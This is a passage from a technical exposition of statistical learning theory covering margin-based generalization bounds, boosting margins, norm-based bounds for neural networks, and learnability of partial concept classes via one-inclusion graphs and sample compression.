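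Bartlett (1998), in *The Sample Complexity of Pattern Classification with Neural Networks*, used this dimension to explain why large networks can learn from few examples. The conference version, *For valid generalization*, gives the penalty as

√((2/n)(d·ln(50en/d)·log₂(1250n) + ln(4/δ))),

where d is the fat-shattering dimension at scale γ/16. For linear functions with R = 1 and γ = 0.1, d can be 25,600, and the penalty is still about 0.5 after 100 million examples. The theorem matters more for its scope than for its constants. It applies to any class of real-valued functions, including some whose signs have infinite VC dimension.

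Finite fat-shattering dimension also gives uniform convergence, but only to an accuracy limited by the scale. Alon and colleagues define the dimension at scale γ using high and low values that lie γ/2 above and below the threshold. For functions with values between −1 and 1 and dimension d at scale γ, they prove that on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples suffice to estimate every function's average to within γ + ε. Earlier results had extra logarithmic factors in the number of examples or a larger multiple of γ in the error.

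### Deriving the bound for linear predictors

For linear functions, a more direct argument gives much better constants. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, based their risk bounds on how well a class of functions can fit random signs. Let the data lie within distance R of the origin, and fix γ in advance. The result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every w with ‖w‖ ≤ 1 satisfies

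true error ≤ (share of training examples with margin below γ) + 2R/(γ√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The proof replaces the count of errors with the ramp loss, a continuous function of the margin. This loss is 1 for margins of zero or less, falls linearly to 0 at γ, and stays at 0 above γ. The average ramp loss on new data is at least the true error, and the average on the sample is at most the share of training examples with margin below γ. The proof therefore only needs to show that these two averages are close for all w at once.

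Consider the largest amount, over all w, by which the true average exceeds the sample average. Replacing one training example changes this amount by at most 1/n, so McDiarmid's inequality keeps it within √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) of its expected value, with probability at least 1 − δ. To bound the expected value, we compare the sample with a second one and swap matching examples by coin flips, as in the classical proof of uniform convergence. This gives at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the ramp losses, which is the expected value of

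the largest value over w of (1/n)(σ_1g_w(x_1, y_1) + … + σ_ng_w(x_n, y_n)),

where g_w is the ramp loss of w and each σ_i is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

Next we remove the ramp. Its slope is never steeper than 1/γ, so by Talagrand's contraction lemma it multiplies the Rademacher complexity by at most 1/γ. Mohri proves the lemma one random sign at a time. With the other signs fixed, averaging over σ_n gives a maximum over pairs of functions, which includes the first function's ramp loss at the last example minus the second's. This difference is at most 1/γ times the absolute difference between their margins. Since the two functions can be swapped, replacing the ramp losses with the margins divided by γ cannot lower the maximum.

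We still have to bound the Rademacher complexity of the margins themselves. Multiplying the coin flip σ_i by the label y_i gives another fair coin flip, so the labels don't affect the complexity. The largest value of w·(σ_1x_1 + … + σ_nx_n) over ‖w‖ ≤ 1 is the length of the vector in brackets. Its expected squared length is ‖x_1‖² + … + ‖x_n‖², as in the averaging argument for the VC dimension, so its expected length is at most R√n. Dividing by n bounds the complexity by R/√n, and multiplying by the factors 2 and 1/γ completes the proof.

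With R = 1, γ = 0.1, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the two penalty terms are 0.063 and 0.004. A linear classifier with margin at least 0.1 on every training example therefore has true error at most 6.7%, whatever the dimension. The sum of the two terms falls below 1 after about 450 examples and reaches 0.05 after about 180,000. The 1998 luckiness bound needs millions of examples at the same margin, but it shrinks roughly like 1/n, so it is better for extremely large samples.

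The bound also applies to the 10,000-dimensional data on which ERM failed. The bad halfspace fitted 2,000 examples and, after some of its weights were rescaled, had a margin of about 0.023 on them. At that γ, the first penalty term is about 1.9, so the bound gives no guarantee. For the good halfspace, with margin 0.1, the bound is 0.47. In unbounded dimension, the ramp losses of linear functions converge uniformly even though their signs do not, because a small change in the score can change the loss only slightly. The guarantee is therefore compatible with the theorem that no total class of bounded VC dimension replaces the margin class.

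### Letting the data choose γ

The derivation fixed γ before the sample was drawn. To remove this restriction, we can prove the bound for a grid of γ values and divide δ among them, as in structural risk minimisation. Worrell's *Margin Theory* uses norms that double at each step, which is equivalent to halving γ.

Suppose R = 1, the grid is 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the k-th value gets failure probability δ/(k(k+1)). If the sample has margin 0.1, we round down to the grid value 1/16. For n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the two terms become 0.101 and 0.005, compared with a total of 0.067 if γ = 0.1 had been chosen in advance. Most of the increase comes from rounding, so a finer grid gives a smaller bound. With grid values 1.1⁻¹, 1.1⁻², 1.1⁻³ and so on, the margin rounds down to 0.092 and the total is 0.075.

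The learner can also choose γ to minimise the whole bound. Suppose every training example has margin at least 0.1, and 97% have margin at least 0.5. At γ = 0.1, the first two terms of the bound are 0 and 0.063. At γ = 0.5, they are 0.03 and 0.013, so counting 3% of the examples as errors gives a smaller total.

Finding a classifier with few margin errors is a separate problem. Mohri points out that even finding the hyperplane with the fewest training errors is NP-complete as the dimension grows. Support vector machines therefore minimise the hinge loss, which keeps rising linearly as the margin becomes more negative. Unlike the ramp loss, it is convex, so efficient algorithms can minimise it.

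### Why boosting can keep improving

Margin bounds became a leading explanation for why boosting's test error can keep falling after its training error reaches zero. In *Boosting the Margin*, Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998) ran AdaBoost with C4.5, a program that learns decision trees, on a dataset of letter images. A single tree had a test error of 13.8%. After five rounds of boosting, the vote of five trees made no training errors and had a test error of 8.4%. After 1,000 rounds, the test error was 3.1%, although the trees now had more than two million nodes in total. An analysis based on the VC dimension of the combined classifier predicts that the test error will eventually rise.

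The training error stayed at zero after round 5, but the margins kept changing. With the tree weights scaled to add up to 1, an example's margin is the total weight of the trees that vote for its true label minus the largest total weight that any wrong label receives. The share of training examples with a margin below 0.5 fell from about 7.7% after five rounds to zero after 100.

Schapire and colleagues prove a margin bound whose penalty does not depend on the number of boosting rounds. As in the disambiguation for boosting, the proof replaces the vote with an average of k randomly drawn base classifiers. For a finite class B of base classifiers, n training examples and margin γ, k is about (4/γ²)·ln(n/ln|B|). If B contains a million classifiers, n = 10,000 and γ = 0.5, then k is about 105, so a vote of 1,000 classifiers with this margin is about as complex as a vote of 105. The penalty is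 approximately √(2·ln(n)·ln|B|/(nγ²)), or 0.32 in this example. Schapire and colleagues describe their bounds as too loose for practical predictions, though the bounds do account for the shape of the error curves.

They also show why AdaBoost increases margins. If the base classifiers' weighted errors in the T rounds are ε_1, …, ε_T, the share of training examples with margin at most γ is at most the product, over all rounds t, of

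2√(ε_t^(1−γ)·(1 − ε_t)^(1+γ)).

If there are 1,000 training examples and every ε_t is at most 0.3, setting γ = 0 shows that no training errors remain after 80 rounds, and setting γ = 0.1 shows that every margin exceeds 0.1 after 155 rounds. The algorithm keeps widening margins because it puts the most weight on the examples with the smallest margins.

Other experiments show that the margin cannot be the whole explanation. Leo Breiman, and separately Adam Grove and Dale Schuurmans, adjusted the votes to make the smallest margin as large as possible, and the test error rose more often than it fell. In one of Breiman's experiments, the test error rose even though the margin of every training example increased. The data set in that experiment had 351 examples, too few for the bounds to apply. Schapire and colleagues acknowledge that such results show the theory is incomplete.

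### The tightest current bounds

The penalty for halfspaces should be smaller when few training examples fall below the margin. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, found the exact rate, up to a constant factor. Let L be the share of training examples with margin at most γ, and let R = 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every halfspace through the origin and every γ between 1/√n and 1 satisfy

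true error ≤ L + c·(√(L·(ln(e/L)/(γ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n)) + ln(eγ²n)/(γ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n),

where c is a constant. The previous best bound, by Grønlund and colleagues in 2020, had ln n in place of the two logarithms that involve L and γ. The table compares the penalties for γ = 0.1 and n = 100,000, ignoring constants and the terms with δ.

| Share L below the margin | Rademacher bound | 2020 bound | 2025 bound |
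|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.032 | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| 1% | 0.032 | 0.022 | 0.015 |
| 10% | 0.032 | 0.045 | 0.026 |

The 2020 bound is worse than the Rademacher bound when L is 10%, which suggested that a better bound was possible.

Both the 2020 and 2025 proofs randomly project the data to about k dimensions and round the weight vector to a grid of e^(O(k)) points. Projection and rounding rarely change a margin by more than γ/2, so a union bound over the grid controls all halfspaces. The 2020 proof makes k large enough that the larger changes are negligible. In the 2025 proof, Larsen and Schalburg show that these changes affect the sample and the distribution by similar amounts and so mostly cancel, which lets them use a smaller k.

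A lower bound from the 2020 work shows that the remaining logarithms are necessary. When L = 0, for some distributions it is fairly likely that a halfspace with margin γ on the whole sample has true error of order ln(γ²n)/(γ²n). The best learner for the partial class has error of order 1/(γ²n), ignoring δ, when the distribution itself has margin γ. The extra logarithm arises because the guarantee covers every halfspace that achieves the margin on the sample.

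The same holds for boosting. Let d be the VC dimension of the base class, and suppose each base classifier has weighted error at most 1/2 − β. Høgsgaard (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost*, proved that after ln(n)/β² rounds AdaBoost has error at most of order

d·ln(nβ²/d)/(nβ²) + ln(1/δ)/n,

and an earlier lower bound matches this over a wide range of sample sizes. By then all training margins exceed β/2, so the result follows from a new margin bound for votes. For votes over a finite set of base classifiers, *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets* (2025) had already found the best possible bound.

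Høgsgaard's proof changes the size of the second sample. Suppose some vote has margin above γ on all n training examples but true error at least ε. Then it misclassifies all m fresh examples with probability at least ε^m. The proof takes m to be about εn/2, pools the two samples, and counts the sets of m examples that could be the ones some vote misclassifies. A coin-flip argument shows that these sets have VC dimension at most of order d/γ², because a vote's margins on the examples it misclassifies are at least γ below its margins on the others. So few sets qualify that the fresh examples almost never form one of them, unless ε is small. The idea for this proof came from work with ChatGPT 5.5.

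We can avoid the logarithm in AdaBoost's error by combining several boosted classifiers. *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers* (2025) shows that a majority vote of three large-margin classifiers has the best possible expected error.

### Neural networks

Neural networks often classify well after training on far fewer examples than they have weights, which VC bounds cannot explain. Bartlett's theorem offers an explanation based on the size of the weights. Training typically produces margins by minimising the squared difference between the output and the label. If the average squared error is 0.01, at most 4% of the training examples can have a margin below 0.5.

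Consider a network with ℓ layers whose inputs have coordinates of size at most B. Suppose the absolute values of the weights entering each unit add up to at most A. Bartlett shows that, with N inputs and ignoring other logarithmic factors, the fat-shattering dimension is at most of order

B²·(cA)^(ℓ(ℓ+1))·log N/γ^(2ℓ)

for some constant c. The number of units does not appear, so a network can be as wide as we like. Bartlett argued that the result supports methods that keep weights small, such as weight decay and early stopping. But the dependence on depth is severe. With A = 2 and ten layers, the power of A alone is 2¹¹⁰, or about 10³³.

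Peter Bartlett, Dylan Foster and Matus Telgarsky reduced this dependence in 2017. They measured each layer by its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. The product of these norms, which is 1,024 for ten layers of spectral norm 2, limits how quickly the output can change with the input. Their penalty is roughly R/(γ√n) times this product, with a correction for how far the weights lie from fixed reference values. In their experiments with AlexNet, an image classifier, margins divided by this measure of complexity were smaller when the network had learned random labels than when it had learned correct ones.

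Larger comparisons were less encouraging. In 2020, Yiding Jiang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks with different settings and tested over 40 measures that might predict the gap between training and test error. Many measures based on norms did poorly, and some rose when the gap fell. Measures of how much the weights can change without worsening the training error did better. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues then judged each measure by its worst performance across experimental settings instead of its average, and found none that predicted the gap reliably in all of them.

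In 2019, Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter identified a more basic obstacle that appears even with linear classifiers. In a simplified version of their example, each input with label y is x = (2y/√n)·u + z, where u is a fixed unit vector and z is random noise of length 3, perpendicular to u. There are so many dimensions that different noise vectors are almost orthogonal. Let w be the sum of y_ix_i over the n training examples. The following table gives the approximate value of y(w·x).

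| Example | Contribution of u | Contribution of the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| New example | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | −9 | −5 |

The classifier is right on almost all new data but wrong on every training example once its noise z is replaced by −z. Since z and −z are equally likely, the reversed sample is as typical as the original. Uniform convergence therefore fails even over only the classifiers that this algorithm returns on typical samples. The margin bound still holds but is useless. After we scale w to length 1, the training margin γ is about 3.6/√n, so with R = 3 the penalty 2R/(γ√n) is about 1.7 for every n. Nagarajan and Kolter found similar behaviour in a neural network trained to separate two concentric spheres.

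In 2024, Michael Gastpar, Ido Nachum, Jonathan Shafer and Thomas Weinberger proved a limit on all bounds computed from the training sample and the learned function alone, including margin bounds. In the overparameterised setting, where the class can fit far more labels than the sample contains, no such bound can be close to the true error for all algorithms and distributions. The same function can fit the same sample whether it is right elsewhere or the remaining labels are random, and the bound has the same value in both cases. It must be large to be valid when the remaining labels are random, so it is loose when the function is right.

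Bounds that also depend on the algorithm face a similar limit if the algorithm learns some distributions well. Neither result rules out a bound that is tight for a restricted set of distributions, but such a bound needs an assumption about the data.

### Which margin problems are learnable

As in the question about robust learning, a class of scores F and a margin γ define a partial class, in which each f is replaced by its sign where |f(x)| ≥ γ and is undefined elsewhere. *Margin in Abstract Spaces* (Ashlagi, Livni and colleagues, 2026) uses this partial class to characterise which margin problems are learnable when the distribution has margin γ. The VC dimension of the partial class is the fat-shattering dimension of F with every threshold r_i fixed at 0. As for any partial class, the problem is learnable exactly when this dimension is finite.

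Fixing the thresholds at 0 can greatly reduce the fat-shattering dimension. For the nondecreasing functions above at γ = 0.1, it falls from 5 to 1, because the sign of a nondecreasing function can change only from negative to positive. Ashlagi and colleagues show that the two dimensions are equal if F is convex and contains −f whenever it contains f. To see why, suppose F γ-shatters some points with thresholds r_i. For any labelling, take a function f that realises it and a function g that realises the opposite labelling. Then (f − g)/2 is also in F and realises the labelling with thresholds at 0, since the r_i cancel. Linear functions with ‖w‖ ≤ 1 satisfy both conditions.

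Ashlagi and colleagues then ask how much geometric structure a margin bound needs. In a metric space, where only distances are defined, let each concept be a ball around some centre. It labels points within distance r of the centre +1 and points farther than R away −1, and is undefined in between. If R ≥ 3r, the class has VC dimension at most 1 in every metric space. If it shattered two points x and x′, some centre would be within r of both, so they would be at most 2r apart. Another centre would be within r of x but more than R from x′, so they would also be more than R − r ≥ 2r apart, which is a contradiction.

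For R < 3r, the class is unlearnable in some metric spaces. One such space, with r = 1, has infinitely many points at distance 2 from one another and a centre for each finite subset of them. Each centre is at distance 1 from the points in its subset, 3 from the remaining points, and 2 from every other centre. These distances satisfy the triangle inequality, and the balls shatter every finite subset of the original points.

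Other spaces allow a much narrower gap. Ivanov and colleagues study balls of radius 1 where the gap is an undefined shell of width δ. In Euclidean space, if the data and the centres lie within distance 2 of the origin, the VC dimension is at most 1,600/δ² + 2 in any number of dimensions. They prove similar bounds for other norms, including the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates.

A similar threshold applies to weighted sums of distance functions, which generalise halfspaces. Ashlagi and colleagues prove that if the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1 and the space has diameter at most 1, the class is learnable at every margin above 1/3. For any margin below 1/3, there is a space in which it is not learnable.

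If F is the class of all 1-Lipschitz functions, whose values at any two points differ by at most the distance between them, a sample has margin γ exactly when its positive and negative points are at least 2γ apart. This is the same assumption as well-separated labels. The fat-shattering dimension of F at scale γ is the 2γ-packing number of the space, and F is learnable at every margin exactly when, for every radius, finitely many balls of that radius cover the space. Infinite-dimensional Euclidean balls fail this condition, but linear functions on them are still learnable at every margin, so distances alone do not explain why linear classifiers succeed.

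Some learnable margin problems cannot be explained by linear classifiers. Kernel methods turn a problem into a linear one by mapping each point to a vector. Ashlagi and colleagues allow maps into any Banach space (a complete normed vector space), as long as the linear scores match the original ones up to constant factors. If linear functions on the space's unit ball are learnable at every margin γ, their fat-shattering dimension grows at most polynomially in 1/γ.

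The counterexample is the class of all functions on the natural numbers with |f(n)| ≤ 1/ln n and values between −1 and 1. At margin γ, the class shatters a set exactly when every number in the set is at most e^(1/γ), so its dimension is 22,026 at γ = 0.1 and about 485 million at γ = 0.05. The dimension is finite for every γ but grows faster than any power of 1/γ, so no map into a learnable Banach space works for all margins.

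For any given γ, we can still express the assumption with a total class. Scores reach γ only at the numbers up to e^(1/γ), so we can use the class of all functions that label those numbers arbitrarily and everything else −1. This total class has the same VC dimension as the partial one.

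## Learning partial concepts directly

With the luckiness framework and margin bounds, we keep total functions and build the assumption into the penalty or the way we count training errors. With partial concepts, we build it into the functions themselves and leave the PAC definition unchanged.

Finite VC dimension still decides what is learnable in the realisable setting, and Alon and colleagues prove that the same condition decides agnostic learnability.

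In the agnostic setting, a learner for a total class is expected to match the error of the best concept. For a partial class, Alon and colleagues use a different benchmark. They take n random examples and find the smallest fraction that any concept in the class gets wrong, counting ⋆ as wrong. The benchmark is the limit of this fraction's expected value, which never decreases as n grows. Suppose the class consists of all functions on the interval from 0 to 1 that are 0 at finitely many points and ⋆ elsewhere, and the data are uniform with label 0. For any sample, some concept in the class labels every example correctly, so the benchmark is 0. Yet each concept has error 1 on the distribution, so if the benchmark were the error of the best concept, a learner that always answered 1 would meet it while getting every label wrong.

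Finite VC dimension is necessary for the same reason as before. The concepts that shatter a set are defined on all of it, so any labelling of the set, with any distribution on it, is an allowed learning problem, and the coin-flip argument applies. The classical proof that finite VC dimension is sufficient does not work here because it relies on uniform convergence. Uniform convergence fails in the example above, since for every sample there is a concept with training error 0 and true error 1.

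### A total class for each sample

On any finite set of points, the labellings given by concepts defined at every point in the set form a total class. Its VC dimension is at most that of the partial class, because the partial class shatters every set that the total class shatters. When the set consists of the training points and the test point, their true labels form one of these labellings in the realisable setting. A learner can therefore work with a small total class, as long as it may use a different one for each sample.

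These small classes do not combine into a single class of total concepts. For example, the earlier toy class can be extended to seven points, with h_t equal to 0 below t, ⋆ at t and 1 above t, for t from 1 to 7. On the points 2, 4 and 6, the fully defined labellings are 111, 011, 001 and 000. On the points 2, 3 and 4, only 111 and 000 remain, because a cut between two of these points would have to fall on one of them. On all seven points, no fully defined labellings remain, because every concept is undefined somewhere. This could not happen with total concepts, because adding a point never removes a labelling of the points already there.

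### The one-inclusion graph

David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced a predictor in 1988 that needs only the labellings of the points being considered. Its one-inclusion graph has a vertex for each labelling and an edge between any two labellings that differ at exactly one point. When the learner knows every label except one and only one vertex fits the known labels, it predicts the label that vertex gives the remaining point. If two vertices fit, they are joined by an edge, and the learner needs a rule for choosing between them.

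The rule comes from an orientation, which gives every edge a direction before the learner sees any labels. The learner predicts the label at the vertex the edge points to. In the example with points 2, 4 and 6, let the edges run 111 → 011 → 001 → 000, and let the true labelling be 011. The table shows what happens when we hide each label in turn.

| Hidden point | Known labels | Labellings that fit | Prediction | True label |
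|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 at point 4, 1 at point 6 | 111, 011 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 at point 2, 1 at point 6 | 011, 001 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 at point 2, 1 at point 4 | 011 | 1 | 1 |

The learner makes one mistake, at point 4. In general, it makes a mistake exactly when the edge points away from the true labelling, so the number of mistakes equals the number of edges leaving that vertex. If both edges at 011 pointed away from it, the learner would make two mistakes. On the points 2, 3 and 4, the graph has two vertices and no edges, so any two labels determine the third and the learner makes no mistakes. Ordinary thresholds would produce four labellings of those points, joined by three edges.

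A good orientation spreads the outgoing edges evenly. If the class has VC dimension d, some orientation has at most d edges leaving each vertex. The proof uses a form of Hall's theorem. If every set of vertices W contains at most d|W| edges, we can assign each edge to one of its ends so that no vertex receives more than d edges. We then point each edge away from the vertex that received it. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) also uses this form of Hall's theorem for agnostic learning.

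It remains to show that a set F of labellings with VC dimension at most d has at most d|F| edges. Remove one point x. Let F′ be the set of labellings of the other points, and let F″ contain those that F extends with both labels at x. Then |F| = |F′| + |F″|. Exactly |F″| edges of F change the label of x, and the number of other edges is at most the number in F′ plus the number in F″. If F″ shatters a set, F shatters that set together with x, so F″ has VC dimension at most d − 1. By induction on the number of points, F has at most

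d|F′| + (d − 1)|F″| + |F″| = d|F|

edges.

If we draw n training examples and one test example from the same distribution, each of the n + 1 examples is equally likely to be the test example. At most d of these choices lead to a mistake, so the expected error is at most d/(n + 1).

For linear classifiers through the origin with R = 1 and γ = 0.1, d is 100, so the expected error is at most 0.05 after 1,999 examples. The Perceptron has a nearly identical guarantee. But the graph argument uses no geometry and also covers the biclique class H_∞, for which no online learner has a mistake bound. *Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* (Kalavasis, Velegkas and Karbasi, 2022) extends the theory of partial concepts to more than two labels.

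### Why fitting the sample is not enough

The one-inclusion predictor does not choose a concept from the class, and some classes cannot be learned by any learner that does. For example, suppose the domain has n points and the class contains every function that is 0 on exactly half of them and ⋆ on the rest. The label 1 never occurs, so the VC dimension is 0 and the all-zero function is always right. But a learner that must output a member of the class has to guess where the target is defined.

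For example, take 1,000 points and a random target defined on 500 of them, with data drawn uniformly from those 500. A learner that has seen s of the 500 must choose 500 − s more from the 1,000 − s points it has not seen. Its expected error is at least (500 − s)/(1,000 − s), which is 44% for s = 100 and 33% for s = 250. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to the size of the domain. Alon and colleagues place copies of this class on larger and larger blocks of the natural numbers to get a class of VC dimension 0 that no such learner can learn from any finite number of examples.

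In this case ERM succeeds over a different class, which contains only the all-zero function. Alon and colleagues show that such a substitute does not always exist. They add the all-zero function to H_∞. The new class still has VC dimension 1, because H_∞ produces at most two labellings of any pair of points and the extra function adds at most one more. Let G be any total class.

- If G does not disambiguate the new class, some sample of k distinct points fits the new class but no member of G. When the data are uniform on those points, every function in G has error at least 1/k, however many examples the learner sees.
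- If G does disambiguate it, G has infinite VC dimension and shatters sets of every size. For a sample of size m, let the data be uniform on a shattered set of 100m points, all labelled 0. Some function in G is 0 on the sample and 1 on the rest of the set. An ERM that returns this function has an error of at least 99%.

So every total class has some ERM that fails, even though a carefully chosen one may work. The support vector machine, for example, is an ERM over halfspaces that learns well when the data have a margin.

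A learner for H_∞ that outputs total functions, whether or not it is an ERM, must also have a set of possible outputs with infinite VC dimension. If the data are uniform on a sample of k distinct points that fits H_∞, then a learner that achieves error below 1/k with enough examples must sometimes return a function that is right on all k points. This holds for every such sample, so the learner's possible outputs disambiguate H_∞, which requires infinite VC dimension.

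Alon and colleagues conjectured that the same is true for linear classifiers with a margin. The theorem of Bourneuf and colleagues implies the conjecture in infinite-dimensional space, by the same argument. Any learner for this task that outputs total functions, including the Perceptron, must therefore use a class of infinite VC dimension, which is unlearnable. The argument about ERM also applies, because H_{R,γ} allows samples in which every label is 0.

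### Sample compression

Sample compression is another standard explanation of why learning works for total classes. A sample compression scheme keeps a few of the m training examples, perhaps with some extra bits, and reconstructs from them a function that is correct on all m. If it keeps only k examples, the other m − k act as a test, and being correct on all of them is strong evidence of low true error. In N dimensions, for instance, N + 1 support vectors are enough to reconstruct the widest-margin hyperplane.

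Littlestone and Warmuth asked in 1986 whether every total class of VC dimension d has a sample compression scheme of size at most proportional to d, and Warmuth later offered $600 for the answer. Shay Moran and Amir Yehudayoff proved in 2016 that every such class has a scheme whose size is bounded by a function of d alone.

Partial classes can violate even this weaker statement. On a domain of n points, a compression scheme of size k has at most n^(O(k)) possible compressed messages. Each message gives one total function, and together these functions disambiguate the class. The biclique class H_n has VC dimension 1, but disambiguating it takes at least n^((log n)^(1−o(1))) functions, so k must be at least (log n)^(1−o(1)). Pabbaraju's graphs raise this lower bound to a constant times log n.

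A compression scheme never needs to store more than order d·log m examples, up to smaller logarithmic factors. For any weights on the m examples, a one-inclusion predictor trained on 3d examples drawn according to those weights has expected error below 1/3. Boosting combines about log m such predictors into a majority vote that classifies the whole sample correctly, and the scheme stores only the examples used to train them.

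The margin class does have a compression scheme of bounded size. If a partial class has Littlestone dimension ℓ, we can start with the best untrained online learner, repeatedly give it an example from the sample that it gets wrong, and stop when none are left. This takes at most ℓ examples, and they determine the learner's predictions. For boundaries through the origin with R = 1 and γ = 0.1, 100 examples are enough in any dimension. A partial class can thus have bounded compression even when no total class of finite VC dimension disambiguates it.

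### The best sample sizes

The one-inclusion graph bounds the average error over training samples, while PAC learning requires low error with probability at least 1 − δ. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth met this requirement by training about log₂(2/δ) predictors on separate samples and keeping the one that does best on fresh examples. Alon and colleagues use the same method for partial classes. It takes on the order of d·log(1/δ)/ε examples, and they asked whether log(1/δ) could be added to d instead of multiplying it, as it can for total classes.

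Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence*, showed that it can. Their learner trains a one-inclusion predictor on the first t examples for every t from n/4 to n − 1, and takes a majority vote. A single predictor is not enough, because some orientations of the one-inclusion graph give the best possible average error but fail too often.

To see why this works, suppose each predictor labels the next example in the sample. The predictor trained on t examples makes a mistake with probability at most d/(t + 1), so the expected number of mistakes from t = n/4 onwards is at most about d·ln 4. Starting from the first example would add a factor of log n. Martingale inequalities, which control sums of random terms that depend on the past, then show that with probability at least 1 − δ the average error of the predictors is at most 4.82(d + ln(2/δ))/n.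 Wherever the majority is wrong, at least half the predictors are wrong, so the vote has error at most

9.64(d + ln(2/δ))/n.

For d = 100, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this requires about 20,300 examples, while the method with separate samples requires about 68,700. No method can improve on the order (d + log(1/δ))/ε, because the lower bound for total classes applies on a shattered set.

In the agnostic setting, Alon and colleagues apply a realisable learner to the largest part of the sample that fits the class. Their bound exceeds the lower bound by a factor of up to log²(d/ε). Zou removed this factor in November 2026, so the optimal sample size is of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε². ChatGPT-6 Astra wrote the first draft of Zou's paper.

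To label a test point x, Zou's learner first draws a rate β uniformly between 0 and 1/2 and flips each training label with probability β. It then finds the fewest mistakes that any concept makes on the altered sample together with x, once with x labelled 1 and once with x labelled 0. The difference between the two counts, averaged over all the random choices, gives a score that favours the label that is easier to fit. When we hide each of n examples in turn, the average error of these scores is exactly

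(smallest error rate on the true labels) + (1/2 − expected smallest error rate on random labels).

This holds because raising β from 0 to 1/2 turns the true labels into random ones, and the scores measure how fast the smallest number of mistakes changes as β rises. A class of small VC dimension cannot fit random labels much better than chance, and Zou proves that the second bracket is at most a constant times √(d/n). The final learner averages the scores over the first t examples for every t, and uses fresh examples to choose the cutoff between the two labels.

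For total classes, Mathiasen and colleagues go further. If the best concept has error L, their learner exceeds it by at most a constant times

√(L(d + log(1/δ))/n) + (d + log(1/δ))/n,

so it needs fewer examples when L is small. Zou's bound for partial classes does not improve in this way.

### Approximate total replacements

Zou's bound on random labels uses total functions that nearly agree with the partial concepts. As mentioned in connection with boosting, for any fixed set of n points, (1/ε)^(c·d·log(1/ε)) total functions are enough for every partial concept to match one of them, with mistakes on at most εn of the points where the concept is defined. In *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale*, Alon and colleagues call such a set an ε-disambiguation and prove that some classes need this many functions, up to the value of c. For total classes, Haussler's earlier bound is only (C/ε)^d.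 If ε is just below 1/n, no mistakes are allowed, and the bound for partial classes becomes n^(O(d·log n)), the same as for exact disambiguation.

The proof turns a learner into a list of functions. Given enough random points with a concept's labels, a learner returns a function close to that concept. The labels can be guessed at random, but with three possible values for each of m points, the guess is right with probability only 3^(−m). Alon and colleagues therefore use a compression scheme, which lets them guess only about d·log(1/ε) examples. This gives a single distribution over total functions, and a function drawn from it has a reasonable chance of being close to any given partial concept. A theorem of Bourneuf, Charbit and Thomassé then gives a finite list with a match for every concept, but doubles the allowed error from ε/2 to ε.

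ERM works again with such a list if the learner knows in advance which n points it must label. It can build the list from the unlabelled points, obtain labels for a random subset, and choose the function from the list that best fits those labels. The counting argument for finite classes shows that on the order of (d·log²(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε labels are enough for an error of order ε on the n points.

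This is not possible in PAC learning, because new test points keep arriving and the list changes with the set of points. When the partial class is H_∞ or the margin class in infinite-dimensional space, no total class of finite VC dimension contains a suitable list for every finite set, even for a fixed ε just below 1/2. This follows from the earlier majority-vote argument.

The approximation also doesn't restrict the total functions at points where a concept is undefined, so two of them can both be close to the same partial concept and still disagree on almost every point. The usual method of bounding how well a class fits random labels then fails, because it needs small steps between closer and closer approximations. Zou replaces the total functions with vectors of numbers between −1 and 1, which can change gradually where the concept is likely to be undefined.

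### The cost of making a prediction

ERM reduces learning to an optimisation problem that people can often solve approximately, even for very large classes. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that their proof supplies no comparable principle for partial classes. The one-inclusion predictor uses the whole training sample for every test point, as a nearest-neighbour method does, and builds a new graph each time, so it does not produce a compact rule that can be stored and applied later.

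By the Sauer–Shelah–Perles lemma, the graph for VC dimension 100 and 2,000 points can have up to about 10¹⁷¹ vertices. The Perceptron can process the same sample with at most one simple update per example. Zou's learner can compute its scores exactly by going through all 2^(n−1) ways of relabelling the other n − 1 points and finding the smallest possible number of mistakes for each.

*Is Efficient PAC Learning Possible with an Oracle* gives a partial answer to this objection. Its learner can access the class only through an oracle, a subroutine that returns only whether some concept in the class fits a given set of labelled points. Daskalakis and Golowich prove that a polynomial number of oracle calls is enough to learn any partial class of finite VC dimension. Before their work, no efficient method was known, even with an oracle that returns the best-fitting concept.

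The algorithm orients an edge without building the full graph. It takes random walks from both ends of the edge and uses the oracle to detect when a walk reaches a labelling that no concept produces. It then points the edge away from the end whose walks tend to leave the graph sooner. The resulting predictor is only moderately better than chance, but boosting makes it accurate. The sample size grows as d³, ignoring logarithmic factors, while the best possible growth is linear in d.

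The method can run no faster than its oracle. For linear classifiers with a margin, a support vector machine can serve as the oracle by computing the widest margin on the labelled points. In the agnostic setting, the oracle must return the smallest achievable error rate, which is already hard to compute for ordinary halfspaces in high dimensions.

Agnostic guarantees for partial classes also have a weakness that faster algorithms would not remove. Since ⋆ counts as an error, if every concept is undefined on at least 60% of the points in every large sample, the benchmark is at least 60%, which is worse than the 50% error expected from random guessing. Counting ⋆ as correct would not help, because a concept undefined on all the data would then have error 0, and no learner could match that on random labels. A narrower margin leaves fewer points undefined but raises the VC dimension, from 100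 at γ = 0.1 to 2,500 at γ = 0.02 if the space has enough dimensions.
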